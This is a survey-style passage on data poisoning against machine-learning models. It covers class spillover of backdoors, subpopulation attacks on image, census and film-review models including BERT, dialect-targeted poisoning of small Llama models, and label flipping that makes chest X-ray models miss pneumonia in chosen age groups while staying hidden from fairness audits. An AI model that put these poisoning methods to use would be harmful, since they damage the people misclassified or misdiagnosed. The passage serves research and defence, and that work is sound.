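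The experiment can't separate these explanations because automobiles and trucks resemble each other, so a class similar to one is likely to be similar to the other. A backdoor from automobiles to frogs would be more informative. Similarity to the source would be the better explanation if the model also classified triggered trucks as frogs, and similarity to the target would be if it did this to other animals instead.

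In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019), the same researchers note that spillover can also occur with visible triggers. Their 2020 paper mentions a pair of glasses as a possible trigger in face recognition. With spillover, a backdoor meant for one person could make the system misidentify other people who wear similar glasses.

Spillover is not inevitable. In an experiment in *Demon in the Variant* (2019), the training data included a small number of correctly labeled, triggered images from other classes, so the model could not fit the data by assigning every triggered image to the target class. It classified 97% of triggered source-class images as the target class but misclassified only 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. Some of those errors would have happened without the trigger. But the 12.1% is an average, so the rate for one similar class could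 be much higher.

### Faint triggers work unevenly

When an attacker tries to affect every class, the average attack success rate can hide large differences between classes. Wei, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks* that these differences grow as the trigger gets fainter. In one test on ImageNet-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned, the model classified an average of 49.5% of images with a faint trigger as the target class. In several classes, including three named in the paper, the rate was at most 30%. If the nine non-target classes count equally, the six unnamed classes must have averaged at least 59%.

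This pattern is partly arithmetic. If a strong trigger succeeds on 99% of images across nine equally sized classes, it must succeed on at least 91% of the images in each class, because the rate in the other eight can't exceed 100%. Success rates can differ widely between classes only when the trigger is weaker.

Wei and colleagues blame how the attack chose images to poison. It picked images that a network tends to learn and then forget during training. With faint triggers, this took many more images from some classes than from others. When they poisoned equal numbers from each class, average attack success rose to 57.5% and every class exceeded 50%. But their method also chose different images within each class, so balancing may not explain the whole increase. In a separate test with a stronger trigger, balancing the classes without their other main change raised average success only from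 64.5% to 67.3%, and they do not report how much it narrowed the gaps between classes.

Distance from the boundary could produce the same unevenness. A faint trigger adds less to the target's score, so it moves only the classes already close to the target. Poisoning equal numbers of randomly chosen images from each class would help separate the two causes, because any large remaining differences could not come from unequal numbers.

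## Poisoning one subpopulation of a dataset

An attacker can carry out a subpopulation attack by adding falsely labelled training examples that resemble members of the chosen group. Jagielski and colleagues tested this attack on small photographs, faces, film reviews and census records. Their attacker can't alter existing training examples or see the victim's data or the model's parameters, but has a separate dataset from the same source and, in most tests, knows the model's architecture.

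### Damage inside and outside the group

Write f for the clean model, f′ for the poisoned one and y for the true label of an input x. Let F(x) be 1 if x belongs to the targeted group and 0 if it does not. Then

target damage = P(f′(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1) − P(f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1)

collateral damage = P(f′(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0) − P(f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0)

Target damage is the rise in the error rate within the group, and collateral damage is the rise everywhere else. Each group counts toward overall error in proportion to its share of the test set, so 50 percentage points of target damage to a group that makes up 1% of the test set add half a point to overall error, about as much as half a point of collateral damage adds.

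Jagielski and colleagues pick groups in two ways. FeatureMatch selects everyone who shares a given combination of annotations, such as race and age. ClusterMatch needs no annotations, because the attacker trains a network on the separate dataset, records its internal responses to each example, compresses them to ten dimensions and uses the results to sort the examples into 100 clusters by similarity. With either method, the attacker then takes examples of the chosen group from the separate dataset, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training data.

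When an attacker clusters inputs by the network's last-layer responses, each cluster contains inputs that the network already represents similarly, so false labels on some should affect the others. In one test on CIFAR-10, the five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 32.7 points of accuracy with this method, but only 18.7 points when the attacker clustered the raw pixels.

### Results on clusters

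The table shows the damage, in percentage points, when the attacker added one poisoned example for each genuine member of the cluster. "All layers" means training adjusted an entire pretrained network, and "last layers" means it adjusted only its final layers.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Worst cluster | Average of five worst | Average collateral damage for those five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
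| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.3% | 34.8 | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, all layers | 86.3% | 73.8 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, last layer | 84.6% | 22.2 | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, all layers | 96.3% | 50.0 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Film reviews, BERT, last layers | 88.9% | 4.9 | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| Film reviews, BERT, all layers | 91.3% | 20.4 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Adult, small network | 83.7% | 37.5 | 34.3 | 1.4 |

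UTKFace is a set of face photographs, and the task is to classify gender. Adult is census data, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. VGG-16 is an older network for images, and BERT is an older network for text.

The largest damage came from adding 126 images (about 0.5%) to the 25,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set, which raised error on the worst cluster by 74 percentage points.

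The collateral damage adds more errors than the damage to the targeted cluster because it applies to nearly the whole test set. Judging by their size in the training data, the five worst face clusters held about 33 test faces each. A rise of 38.5 points means about 13 more errors in such a cluster, while a rise of 2.9 points across the other 6,000 faces means about 175 more. Overall error would rise from 3.7% to about 6.8%, which a developer with a clean model for comparison would notice. The CIFAR-10 attack is harder to notice because overall accuracy falls by less than 2 points, but most of its additional errors also fall outside the cluster.

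The poison may not have caused all of these errors. Each cluster needed its own training run, and ranking the runs by damage to the target also tends to select runs that trained poorly overall.

### What two clean runs would show

As with classes, the worst of 100 clusters would appear damaged even if neither training run had any poison. Suppose that the two runs differ on whether they classify 10% of test images correctly, with each run correct on half of those images. For a cluster of n test images, the difference in accuracy between the runs then has a standard deviation of about √(0.10/n). That is 3.2 percentage points for 100 images, the average size of a CIFAR-10 cluster in the test set. The worst of 100 such clusters would appear to lose about 8 points, and the five worst about 6 on average. With 50 images per cluster, these losses would be about 11 and 9 points.

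Chance therefore can't explain losses of 62 or 74 points. But it could explain the whole result for film reviews when Jagielski and colleagues trained only BERT's last layers. They tested 30 clusters, which would average about 250 test reviews each. Under the same assumption, comparing two clean runs would give a worst loss of about 4 points and an average loss of about 3 for the five worst clusters. The measured figures were 4.9 and 2.9.

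The result was also weak in a test where the attacker did not know the victim's architecture and formed the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network. The ten worst clusters lost an average of 15.5 to 15.9 points at every dose, although the largest dose was four times the smallest. If the poison had caused this loss, more poison should have increased it. Chance does not explain the loss well either, because it would have separated the worst cluster from the others by more than the observed gap of roughly half a point.

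### The demographic examples

With FeatureMatch, Jagielski and colleagues attacked recognisable demographic groups. When the attacker added two poisoned examples for each genuine one, accuracy for Black women in the Adult dataset whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. In UTKFace, accuracy for people over 60 in the category that includes Latino and Middle Eastern faces fell from 100% to 60%. The UTKFace model received only pixels, so it had learned something related to age and ethnicity from the images alone.

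Jagielski and colleagues don't give the number of test examples in either group, but a single group would need at least 116 people to produce both 91.4% and 76.7% after rounding. With 116 people, the clean model would misclassify 10 and the poisoned model 27, a difference too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test examples. But they say that they removed Adult groups with more than 100 examples. Either that limit applied to a different part of the data, or the percentages are averages over several runs. For example, four runs on 29 people could give the same percentages, and the poisoned model would then misclassify only about four more people per run.

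The evidence for the UTKFace group is weaker because the group may have had very few test faces. If the figures come from one run, an accuracy of 60% means the number of test faces was a multiple of five. With five faces, the attack would have changed two answers, and the Wilson interval for the poisoned accuracy would run from 23% to 88%. With ten faces, it would have changed four answers, which is still not significant under McNemar's test. The loss was also exactly 40 points at all three doses, which would happen if the model misclassified the same few faces each time.

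This one group also dominates the averages. At the lowest dose, the five worst UTKFace groups lost an average of 9.4 points, but the other four averaged a loss of less than 2 points. In the same experiments, the group of White people aged 30 to 45 lost 15.2 points. That group is probably much larger, so its smaller loss may be better evidence that the attack works on demographic groups.

### A limit on automatic defences

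Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learners cannot resist this attack. Suppose the training data contain n examples from k non-overlapping groups, and the learner can identify each input's group. There are two possible labels, and the learner gives every member of a group the label most common among that group's training examples.

In a dataset of n examples split into k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k examples. The attacker adds a copy of each with the opposite label, which ties the group's vote and makes it impossible to tell from the data which half is genuine. One more false label would give the attacker the majority. The other groups are unaffected because the vote is taken separately within each group.

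With 1,000 examples and five groups, the theorem gives a limit of 200 poisoned examples. Far fewer are enough when the groups are uneven in size. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, it will have about ten examples in the dataset and almost never more than 20, so 20 poisoned examples will nearly always be enough.

The proof assumes that the learner makes its decisions separately for each group. Earlier theoretical work showed that nearest-neighbour classifiers and some very large linear models behave this way, and suggested that neural networks do too. Jagielski and colleagues note that their own results only partly fit this assumption, since some groups were hard to attack and none fell to 0% accuracy, even when false examples outnumbered genuine ones two to one.

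They also note that the theorem covers only defences without human input. A person who checks a few labels from the group can break the tie. To do that systematically, developers need a carefully labelled validation set that includes the attacked group, so they must know beforehand which groups to include.

### Existing defences

TRIM, a defence designed against attacks on overall accuracy, trains a model, removes the examples the model fits worst and trains again. This can backfire when the poison outnumbers the genuine examples in a group, because the model then fits the false labels and TRIM treats the genuine examples as outliers. Jagielski and colleagues demonstrated this failure on an artificial dataset in which 30 poisoned points outnumbered the 20 genuine points in a group.

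On UTKFace, they gave TRIM and a similar defence, SEVER, the exact number of poisoned examples. Results varied widely across four heavily damaged clusters. At the largest dose, TRIM reduced target damage from 48 points to −2 in one cluster, but damage rose from 24 to 26 in another. Averaged over the four clusters, damage fell from 33 points to 12 with TRIM and to 17.5 with SEVER. That is better than their overall conclusion suggests, but they chose these clusters because the damage without a defence was high, so a fresh training run would tend to show less damage even if the defence did nothing.

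In one UTKFace test, activation clustering found every poisoned example, but it discarded 25.7% of the training data, or about 1,800 faces, to remove about 40 poisoned ones. Damage to the targeted cluster fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points, and error outside the cluster rose by 3.8 points.

The remaining 18.8 points need another explanation, because no poison was left. The model may have needed the discarded faces to classify this cluster (a later section examines this kind of harm), or accuracy on the cluster may vary this much between runs. Training a model on the clean data with a random quarter removed would help distinguish these explanations.

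The other results were worse. The spectral signatures defense, which looks for unusual directions in a network's internal responses, discarded 15% of the film reviews and caught 13.3% of the poison. Discarding the same number of reviews at random would have caught about as much.

### Which groups are easiest to harm

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, studied why some groups are easier to poison than others. They attacked linear support vector machines, which are simple enough to study in detail, with methods stronger than random label flipping. For each group, they looked for the smallest amount of poison, as a share of the clean training set, that would make the model misclassify at least half of the group.

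They tested 12,317 clusters in artificial two-dimensional data and 2,736 groups in Adult. Each Adult group consisted of low earners who shared up to three attributes, such as occupation and sex. Another 1,602 groups, 37% of all the Adult groups they formed, needed no poison because the clean model already misclassified at least half of their members.

Nearly every cluster was easy to poison when the two classes overlapped heavily, but the amount of poisoned data needed varied much more when the classes were well separated. In one artificial dataset, it ranged from just over 5% to just under 36% of the training set.

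The best predictor of how hard a group was to attack was the loss difference. This is how much worse the clean data is fitted by the best model that misclassifies at least half of the group than by the clean model. It is small for a cluster at the edge of its class, because a slight turn of the boundary cuts the cluster off. It is large for a cluster surrounded by its own class, because a straight boundary can't reach the cluster without misclassifying its neighbours. The correlation is partly built in, since the attack pushes the victim towards such a model. Group size, clean accuracy and clean loss each failed to predict the difficulty on its own.

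This is hard to translate into a rule about people. Among Adult groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, a group was generally easier to attack if more people with the same attributes had high incomes. But groups that also matched on this measure still varied widely in how much poison the attack needed. In one example from Rose and colleagues, two groups of female clerical workers were similar in size and equally well classified without poison. The attack needed poison equal to 2% of the training set (about 310 examples) for those the census listed as "unmarried", and 7% (about 1,100) for those listed as "not in family".

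Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, found that attack success also varies widely between individual images. Their attacker slightly alters correctly labelled training images to make the model misclassify one known test image. The researchers trained 100 clean networks on CIFAR-10 and recorded how often the networks classified each test image correctly during training. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 aeroplanes that the networks recognised most consistently, and 93.83% of the time on the 50 they recognised least consistently.

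Some images in the second set may have needed little or no poison. As an example of an easy target, Xu and colleagues give a car that clean networks classified correctly less than 3% of the time. But the gap remained, at 46.8% against 90.5%, in a further test that compared only aeroplanes the clean model ended up recognising with high confidence. The measure did not work on TinyImageNet, where the least consistently recognised images were harder to poison in three of four comparisons.

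On CIFAR-10, the images whose predictions vary most during clean training are also the easiest to poison. The same may be true of clusters. If so, the clusters that rank highest for damage are also the ones where it is hardest to tell whether the poison or chance caused it.

### Group size and model size

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) asked whether larger models are easier to poison. They ran 1,626 attacks on groups defined by annotations in Adult, CelebA and CivilComments, a collection of internet comments that people labeled toxic or harmless. The attacker flipped existing labels instead of adding examples. At the main poisoning level, two-thirds of the targeted group's training labels were false.

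At that dose, average target damage was 89% higher in the largest model than in the smallest on Adult, 45% higher on CivilComments and 22% higher on CelebA. With half of the labels flipped, the increases were 82%, 27% and 0%. The cluster results in the table above are consistent with this, since damage was greater when training adjusted all layers of a network.

The pattern is less regular for individual groups. At the main dose, the largest text model was less accurate than the smallest on 21 of 32 comment groups. If each model were equally likely to do worse on any group, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine.

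Model size mattered most for groups of medium size, such as the 314 harmless comments that mention Buddhists. Flipping about 210 of their labels, less than 0.1% of the training set, caused 2 points of target damage in the smallest text model and 82 points in a larger one. If the test set had the same mix of comments, it included about 156 from this group, far too many for chance to explain an 80-point gap. This damage would hurt people whose harmless comments a moderation system removes.

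Poisoning did a lot of damage to large groups regardless of model size, but little to the smallest groups, where damage averaged 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA.

The two studies set the dose differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding by Rose and colleagues that group size does not predict vulnerability. Rose and colleagues measured the poison needed to damage a group as a share of the whole dataset, while Gupta and colleagues poisoned each group in proportion to its own size. If the amount needed doesn't depend on group size, a proportional dose will be more than enough for large groups and too little for small ones.

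The resistance of small groups also shows where the impossibility theorem may fail in practice. In the theorem, the smallest group is the easiest to attack because the learner treats it as a unit. The smallest CelebA group contains 226 older, slim people with blond hair, pale skin and no beard. A network that classifies gender is unlikely to treat them as a unit, so false labels on some may not affect the others. Gupta and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the greater damage on Adult, where the attributes that define a group are part of the model's input.

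They also extend the theorem from the smallest group to any group. Their proof allows for flipping twice as many labels as the group's expected size, which is more than an attacker could usually flip. Under their assumptions, flipping just over half of the group's labels is enough if all the genuine labels agree.

Attackers with more access can do more damage. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), the attacker compromises the software that trains the model and flips the labels of one cluster during the last two passes through the data. Even a large vision transformer then assigned nearly every test member of the cluster to the attacker's chosen class. Accuracy hardly changed on classes other than the cluster's own, but that comparison leaves out the rest of the cluster's class, where collateral damage is most likely.

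### Language models

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, aimed a similar attack at speakers of African American Vernacular English. They fine-tuned small instruction-tuned Llama models on ordinary instructions mixed with prompts in the dialect whose replies expressed racist stereotypes. They then gave the models prompts in the dialect and their translations into standard American English, and scored the replies for toxicity with an automatic classifier.

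| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1B model: dialect | 1B model: standard | 3B model: dialect | 3B model: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3,800 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 40 | 3,960 | 7.99 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 1.21 |
| 200 | 3,996 | 23.84 | 11.5 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
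| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

Replies to the dialect were more toxic than replies to standard English in every row of the table, including the one without poison. At the highest poison rate, 200 examples among about 4,000, the gap widened in both models. Abbas and colleagues also conclude that standard English was largely unaffected and that the larger model was more vulnerable, but the table supports neither claim well. In the smaller model, toxicity for standard English rose from 0.30 to 11.5 at the highest rate. The larger model had the higher dialect score in only three of the six poisoned settings, and in four of the six its dialect score was lower than without poison.

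Toxicity scores can also miss part of the harm. Abbas and colleagues used GPT-4o as a second judge, and it flagged racial stereotypes in replies that the toxicity classifier had scored as mild.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests that poisoned text could more easily make up a large share of the web text in languages that have little text online, which would put developers of non-English models at greater risk. The paper does not test this.

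## Missed pneumonia in chosen patient groups

A subpopulation attack on a medical model can make it miss disease in one group of patients. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested such an attack on a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They flipped labels only from pneumonia to "no finding", so that the model would learn to classify sick patients in the group as healthy. This error, called underdiagnosis, can delay treatment.

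They used 26,684 frontal chest X-rays from a public pneumonia-detection challenge (RSNA), and split them into about 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They trained a DenseNet121, a common image network, with five-fold cross-validation, so each setting has five runs. They attacked 17 groups in turn: the two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of sex and age. For each group they flipped 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its pneumonia labels in both the training and validation data, but kept the test labels correct.

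### Missed cases and a steady AUROC

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model declares healthy. The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of patients declared healthy who have pneumonia:

FNR = FN / (FN + TP)

FOR = FN / (FN + TN)

FN is the number of missed pneumonia cases, TP the number of detected cases, and TN the number of healthy patients the model correctly clears. FNR is therefore 1 minus the recall on pneumonia, and FOR is 1 minus the precision of "no finding" predictions.

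Suppose a test set has X-rays of 1,000 children, 200 of them with pneumonia, and an attack doubles the number of missed cases. The numbers are invented:

| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia cases missed | 40 | 80 |
| Healthy children called sick | 100 | 40 |
| FNR | 20% | 40% |
| FOR | 5.4% | 9.5% |
| Accuracy on children | 86% | 88% |

Accuracy on children rises because the poisoned model also gives fewer false alarms, so a table of accuracy by age group would make the attack look like an improvement.

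AUROC (called AUC in earlier sections) can also hide the harm, because it depends only on how the model's scores rank sick patients against healthy ones. The model reports pneumonia when a score passes a threshold. If an attack lowers all children's scores without changing their order, AUROC for children stays the same, but more children with pneumonia score below the threshold and are missed.

Random label flipping should do almost exactly this. Let p be the probability of pneumonia that an ideal classifier would give an X-ray after training on correct labels. Let r be the share of the group's pneumonia labels that the attacker flips, and g the probability, judging by the image alone, that the patient belongs to the group. If an image indicates the same risk inside and outside the group, the probability after poisoning is

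p′ = p × (1 − r × g).

If the model can always recognise a child, g is 1 for children, and flipping 75% of their pneumonia labels (r = 75%) cuts each child's predicted probability of pneumonia to a quarter. At a threshold of 20%, the model then detects only the sick children whose probability would have been at least 80% after clean training. The children's probabilities stay in the same order until r reaches 100%, when they all become zero.

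For patients aged 0 to 20, Kulkarni and colleagues found no significant difference in AUROC between 0% and 75% label flipping, but the false negative rate and false omission rate both rose significantly. The group's AUROC fell from 1 point above the overall figure at 75% flipping to 5 points below it at 100%.

### Whether the model can recognise the group

The formula also implies that the harm stays within the group only if the model can tell which patients belong to it. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) made this argument in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* and tested it on eleven combinations of dataset and patient attribute. In each, they relabelled 25% of one group's disease cases as healthy. They also trained separate classifiers to predict the attribute from the image, with AUCs ranging from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986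 for sex in chest X-rays.

When the AUC for predicting group membership was below 0.9, neither group lost a significant amount of accuracy, because the mislabelled cases were a small share of the data and the model treated both groups alike. When the AUC was higher, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy than the other. Age, race and sex could be predicted from chest X-rays with an AUC above 0.9 in every test, which makes chest X-rays well suited to an attack on one group.

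Removing the demographic information should then spread the harm instead of preventing it. Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Medical AI*, flipped the lung-cancer labels of one sex in data from chest CT scans. As they flipped a larger share of the labels, the difference in recall between the sexes approached 100 points. When they processed the data to hide age and sex and flipped men's one-year cancer labels, the difference never exceeded 4.6 points.

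That is weaker evidence of protection than it seems, because Zheng and colleagues report only the difference under attack. A model that found no cancers in either sex would have a difference of zero. The measure also omits the direction of the error. If the attack flipped labels in both directions, flipping every man's label would label all men without cancer as having it, and the large difference could come from a model that predicts cancer for nearly every man.

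### Validation data with the same false labels

An attacker who changes labels before the developer splits the data poisons the validation set too. The developer then measures how well the model agrees with the false labels. At 75% flipping, three out of four children with pneumonia in the validation set carry the label "no finding", so a model that detects the disease in them appears to be wrong. Kulkarni and colleagues monitored validation loss during training, and on poisoned labels this measure favours a model that has learned to reproduce them.

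The developer can still estimate the true FNR from the share of labelled pneumonia cases that the model misses, because the attacker chose which labels to flip at random and the remaining cases are a random sample of the sick children. But the validation set holds only about 173 X-rays of patients aged 0 to 20. If a fifth of them show pneumonia, 75% flipping leaves about nine labelled cases. The developer might sooner notice that pneumonia had become unusually rare in this age group. An attacker who flipped only the labels of subtle cases would defeat the FNR check, because the model would still detect the obvious cases that kept their labels.

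False validation labels can also add to the harm if the developer uses them to set the threshold. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained a network to identify dense breast tissue on mammograms. For one scanner manufacturer at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the lower of two dense categories as not dense. They set the threshold so that 10% of the validation images labelled "not dense" exceeded it. The table gives recall on dense tissue for the manufacturer whose labels they changed.

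| Manufacturer | Share of images | All labels clean | Only training labels biased | Training and validation labels biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |

With biased validation labels, correct detections among the mislabelled patients count as false alarms, which raises the threshold. As a result, recall in the Hologic group fell by 38 points. Clean validation labels nearly removed the harm to this group, because it was the largest and the threshold fell with its scores. They helped the GE and Fujifilm groups little, because images from Hologic scanners largely determined the threshold. Clean validation labels therefore protect a small group only if the developer also checks that group separately.

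### What the vulnerability measure captures

Kulkarni and colleagues summarise each attack in a number, ν, which they call vulnerability. They take the gap between the targeted group's FNR and the overall FNR, and fit a logistic curve to it as the share of flipped labels r increases:

f(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α − νr)).

The slope ν is positive if the group falls behind the overall rate as the dose grows. The study used the RSNA test set and two large public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC.

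| Targeted group | Share of training images | ν on RSNA | ν on CheXpert | ν on MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44% | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Men | 56% | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Ages 0–20 | 6% | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| Ages 20–40 | 25% | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Ages 40–60 | 44% | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Ages 60–80 | 24% | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |
| Over 80 | 1% | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.81 |

ν does not count additional missed patients, so 3.85 against 0.94 does not mean four times the harm. A logistic curve lies between 0 and 1, whereas the gap can be negative, so the fit probably did not use the gaps themselves. The values suggest that it used only whether the group's FNR was above or below the overall rate. When the attack targeted women, ν was 3.91 for women and exactly −3.91 for men, and the values mirror each other in the same way on CheXpert and MIMIC. An above-or-below fit would produce this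 symmetry, because men must be below the overall rate whenever women are above it. The gaps themselves would be equal in size only if both sexes had equally many pneumonia cases.

If that reading is right, ν is high for a group whose FNR starts below the overall rate and rises above it. A group whose FNR is already above the overall rate in the clean model would stay above it at every dose, so its ν would be near zero however many more patients the model missed. This could explain why ν is only 0.89 for patients over 80, despite what Kulkarni and colleagues call a large difference in FNR. They attribute the low score to the small sample, and 50 test images are too few for any safe conclusion about that group.

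The comparison between the sexes is also fragile. Women were more vulnerable than men with DenseNet121, but men were more vulnerable with ResNet50 (4.31 against 3.70) and InceptionV3 (5.48 against 3.46). The age result is steadier, since ν was highest for ages 0 to 20 and lowest for ages 40 to 60 with all three networks when the over-80s are left out.

Whether small groups are more vulnerable depends on the measure of vulnerability. Kulkarni and colleagues considered two alternatives to ν. With one, the rank correlation between vulnerability and group size was −0.89, so smaller groups strongly tended to be more vulnerable. With ν, the correlation was +0.34 and not significant. They chose ν because it also identified other groups that an attack affected.

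Part of the strong negative correlation is arithmetic. If the targeted group has a share w of all pneumonia cases, then

group FNR − overall FNR = (1 − w) × (group FNR − FNR of everyone else).

A large group raises the overall rate it is compared with. If a group's rate is 10 points above everyone else's, it is 9.4 points above the overall rate when the group has 6% of the cases, but 5.6 points above when it has 44%. Target damage avoids this problem because it leaves everyone else out of the comparison.

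### Harm that closes a gap between groups

Before poisoning, patients aged 0 to 20 had a lower FNR than average. At 50% flipping, their FNR was still 4 points below the overall rate, but at 75% it was 5 points above. The two rates should be about equal at some level of flipping in between. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that an attacker could aim for that level, and a comparison between groups would show nothing unusual.

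Suppose a clean model misses 10% of sick children and 20% of other sick patients. An attack that raises the children's false-negative rate to 20% doubles the number of sick children the model misses, but it also closes the 10-point gap between the groups. An auditor who checks only for differences between groups would conclude that fairness had improved. To see the harm, the auditor needs the children's false-negative rate from before the attack or a fixed limit for every group.

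The exact crossing point is uncertain. The RSNA test set has 415 X-rays of patients aged 0 to 20, and if a fifth of them show pneumonia, a false negative rate of 20% has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. Neither the 4-point nor the 5-point gap was statistically significant. Kulkarni and colleagues count this lack of significance as evidence that the attack is undetectable, but a test based on five runs can easily miss a difference of that size.

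Young patients make up 8% of the test images, so if pneumonia is equally common at all ages, a 10-point rise in their false negative rate raises the overall rate by 0.8 points. For women, who make up 41%, the same rise would add about 4 points unless the model missed fewer men. Other attacks on medical models have clearly lowered overall accuracy. In *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*, Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers for Parkinson's disease with poisoning and leaked labels, and accuracy fell by 10% to 20%.

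### Other hospitals and neighbouring ages

A model that has learned to miss pneumonia in one group can make the same error at new hospitals. The attack on ages 60 to 80 had almost the same ν on CheXpert and MIMIC as on the original test set, and the attacks on either sex also transferred. The FOR results were less consistent. For ages 60 to 80, the slope based on FOR was 2.06 on RSNA but −1.83 on CheXpert and −0.43 on MIMIC. FOR depends on how common pneumonia is in each group as well as on how often the model misses it, so it can differ between hospitals even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

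The attack on ages 0 to 20 did not transfer to CheXpert or MIMIC. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, these datasets contain no pediatric patients, so their few patients in this age band are young adults. The model had apparently learned to miss pneumonia in bodies that look like a child's, which a test on adults could not reveal. A hospital that tested a purchased model only on adult X-rays would also fail to detect this flaw.

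The attack also harms groups of similar age to the target. Targeting ages 60 to 80 gave ages 40 to 60 a ν of 1.74, and targeting boys and young men gave girls and young women a ν of 2.45. This follows from the formula for p′. If the model assigns a 50% chance that a 58-year-old belongs to the 60–80 group, flipping all of that group's pneumonia labels also halves the 58-year-old's predicted probability of pneumonia.

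When Kulkarni and colleagues targeted female patients aged 0 to 20, ν was −0.18 for that group but 1.99 for male patients of the same age, which looks odd. The model may have treated both sexes alike at that age while the girls were already above the overall rate, which would keep their ν near zero. The girls' group also had only 137 test images, so the result could be due to chance.

### Poisoning or ordinary bias

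Even without an attack, models miss disease more often in some patient groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three public collections and measured how often the models classified patients with a labelled disease as healthy. In one collection, MIMIC, the rates were higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The same groups had fewer false alarms. An attack that made a model miss pneumonia in young patients would therefore produce errors that doctors already have reason to expect.

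A steady AUROC with unequal error rates can also occur without poisoning. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared race groups in 117 unpoisoned chest X-ray models. Within each of two hospitals, AUROC did not differ significantly between the groups in any model, but the rate of false alarms differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gap was 12 false alarms per 100 disease-free X-rays at the first and 6 at the second. These models resemble Kulkarni's in the pattern of AUROC and thresholds, but differences in recall were not significant, so the models were not shown to miss more disease in one group than another.

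Such gaps can have several ordinary causes. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues that groups can differ in their mix of patients, how common each disease is, and how accurately doctors or software labelled the images. If the same threshold is used for every group, the first two differences can cause unequal error rates even when every label is correct.

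Children complicate this further because their anatomy differs from adults'. The review *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* found that models trained on adults did worse on children, especially those under two. The direction of the errors may help distinguish this from poisoning. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, models trained to detect enlarged hearts in adults raised more false alarms the younger the child was. Flipping pneumonia labels to "no finding" should instead reduce false alarms.

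Labelling errors are the hardest cause to distinguish from an attack, because both can produce identical training data. Jones and colleagues flipped a quarter of one group's disease labels to imitate biased diagnosis by doctors, and Kulkarni and colleagues made the same kind of change to imitate an attacker. No test of the resulting model could distinguish the two. The audit may not even establish that the model is biased. Bernhardt and colleagues explain that if the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, a fair model can look unfair because it finds disease in patients labelled healthy, and an unfair model can look fair.

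Ordinary bias can also come from sources other than mislabelling. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that had learned from X-rays and the accompanying reports without any disease labels. How often the model missed disease varied more between patient groups than it did for three radiologists reading the same images, although the reports may have passed on some bias from the doctors who wrote them.

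In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical attack by a hospital insider on a pneumonia model. They estimate that detection would take 6 to 12 months, partly because the errors would resemble known disparities.

Experts would correct false labels from any source by rereading the X-rays. Finding out whether someone tampered with the labels requires records from outside the model, such as a log of label changes or the radiologists' original reports. If a report describes pneumonia but the label is "no finding", the error arose after the diagnosis, through tampering or through the software that turned reports into labels. If the report doesn't mention the pneumonia, the original diagnosis is the more likely cause.

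## Poisoning that widens fairness gaps

Auditors often compare groups of people with a fairness metric, a single number that measures how differently a model treats two groups. Since 2020, researchers have designed poisoning attacks that increase this number. The accompanying change in accuracy ranges from almost none to very large.

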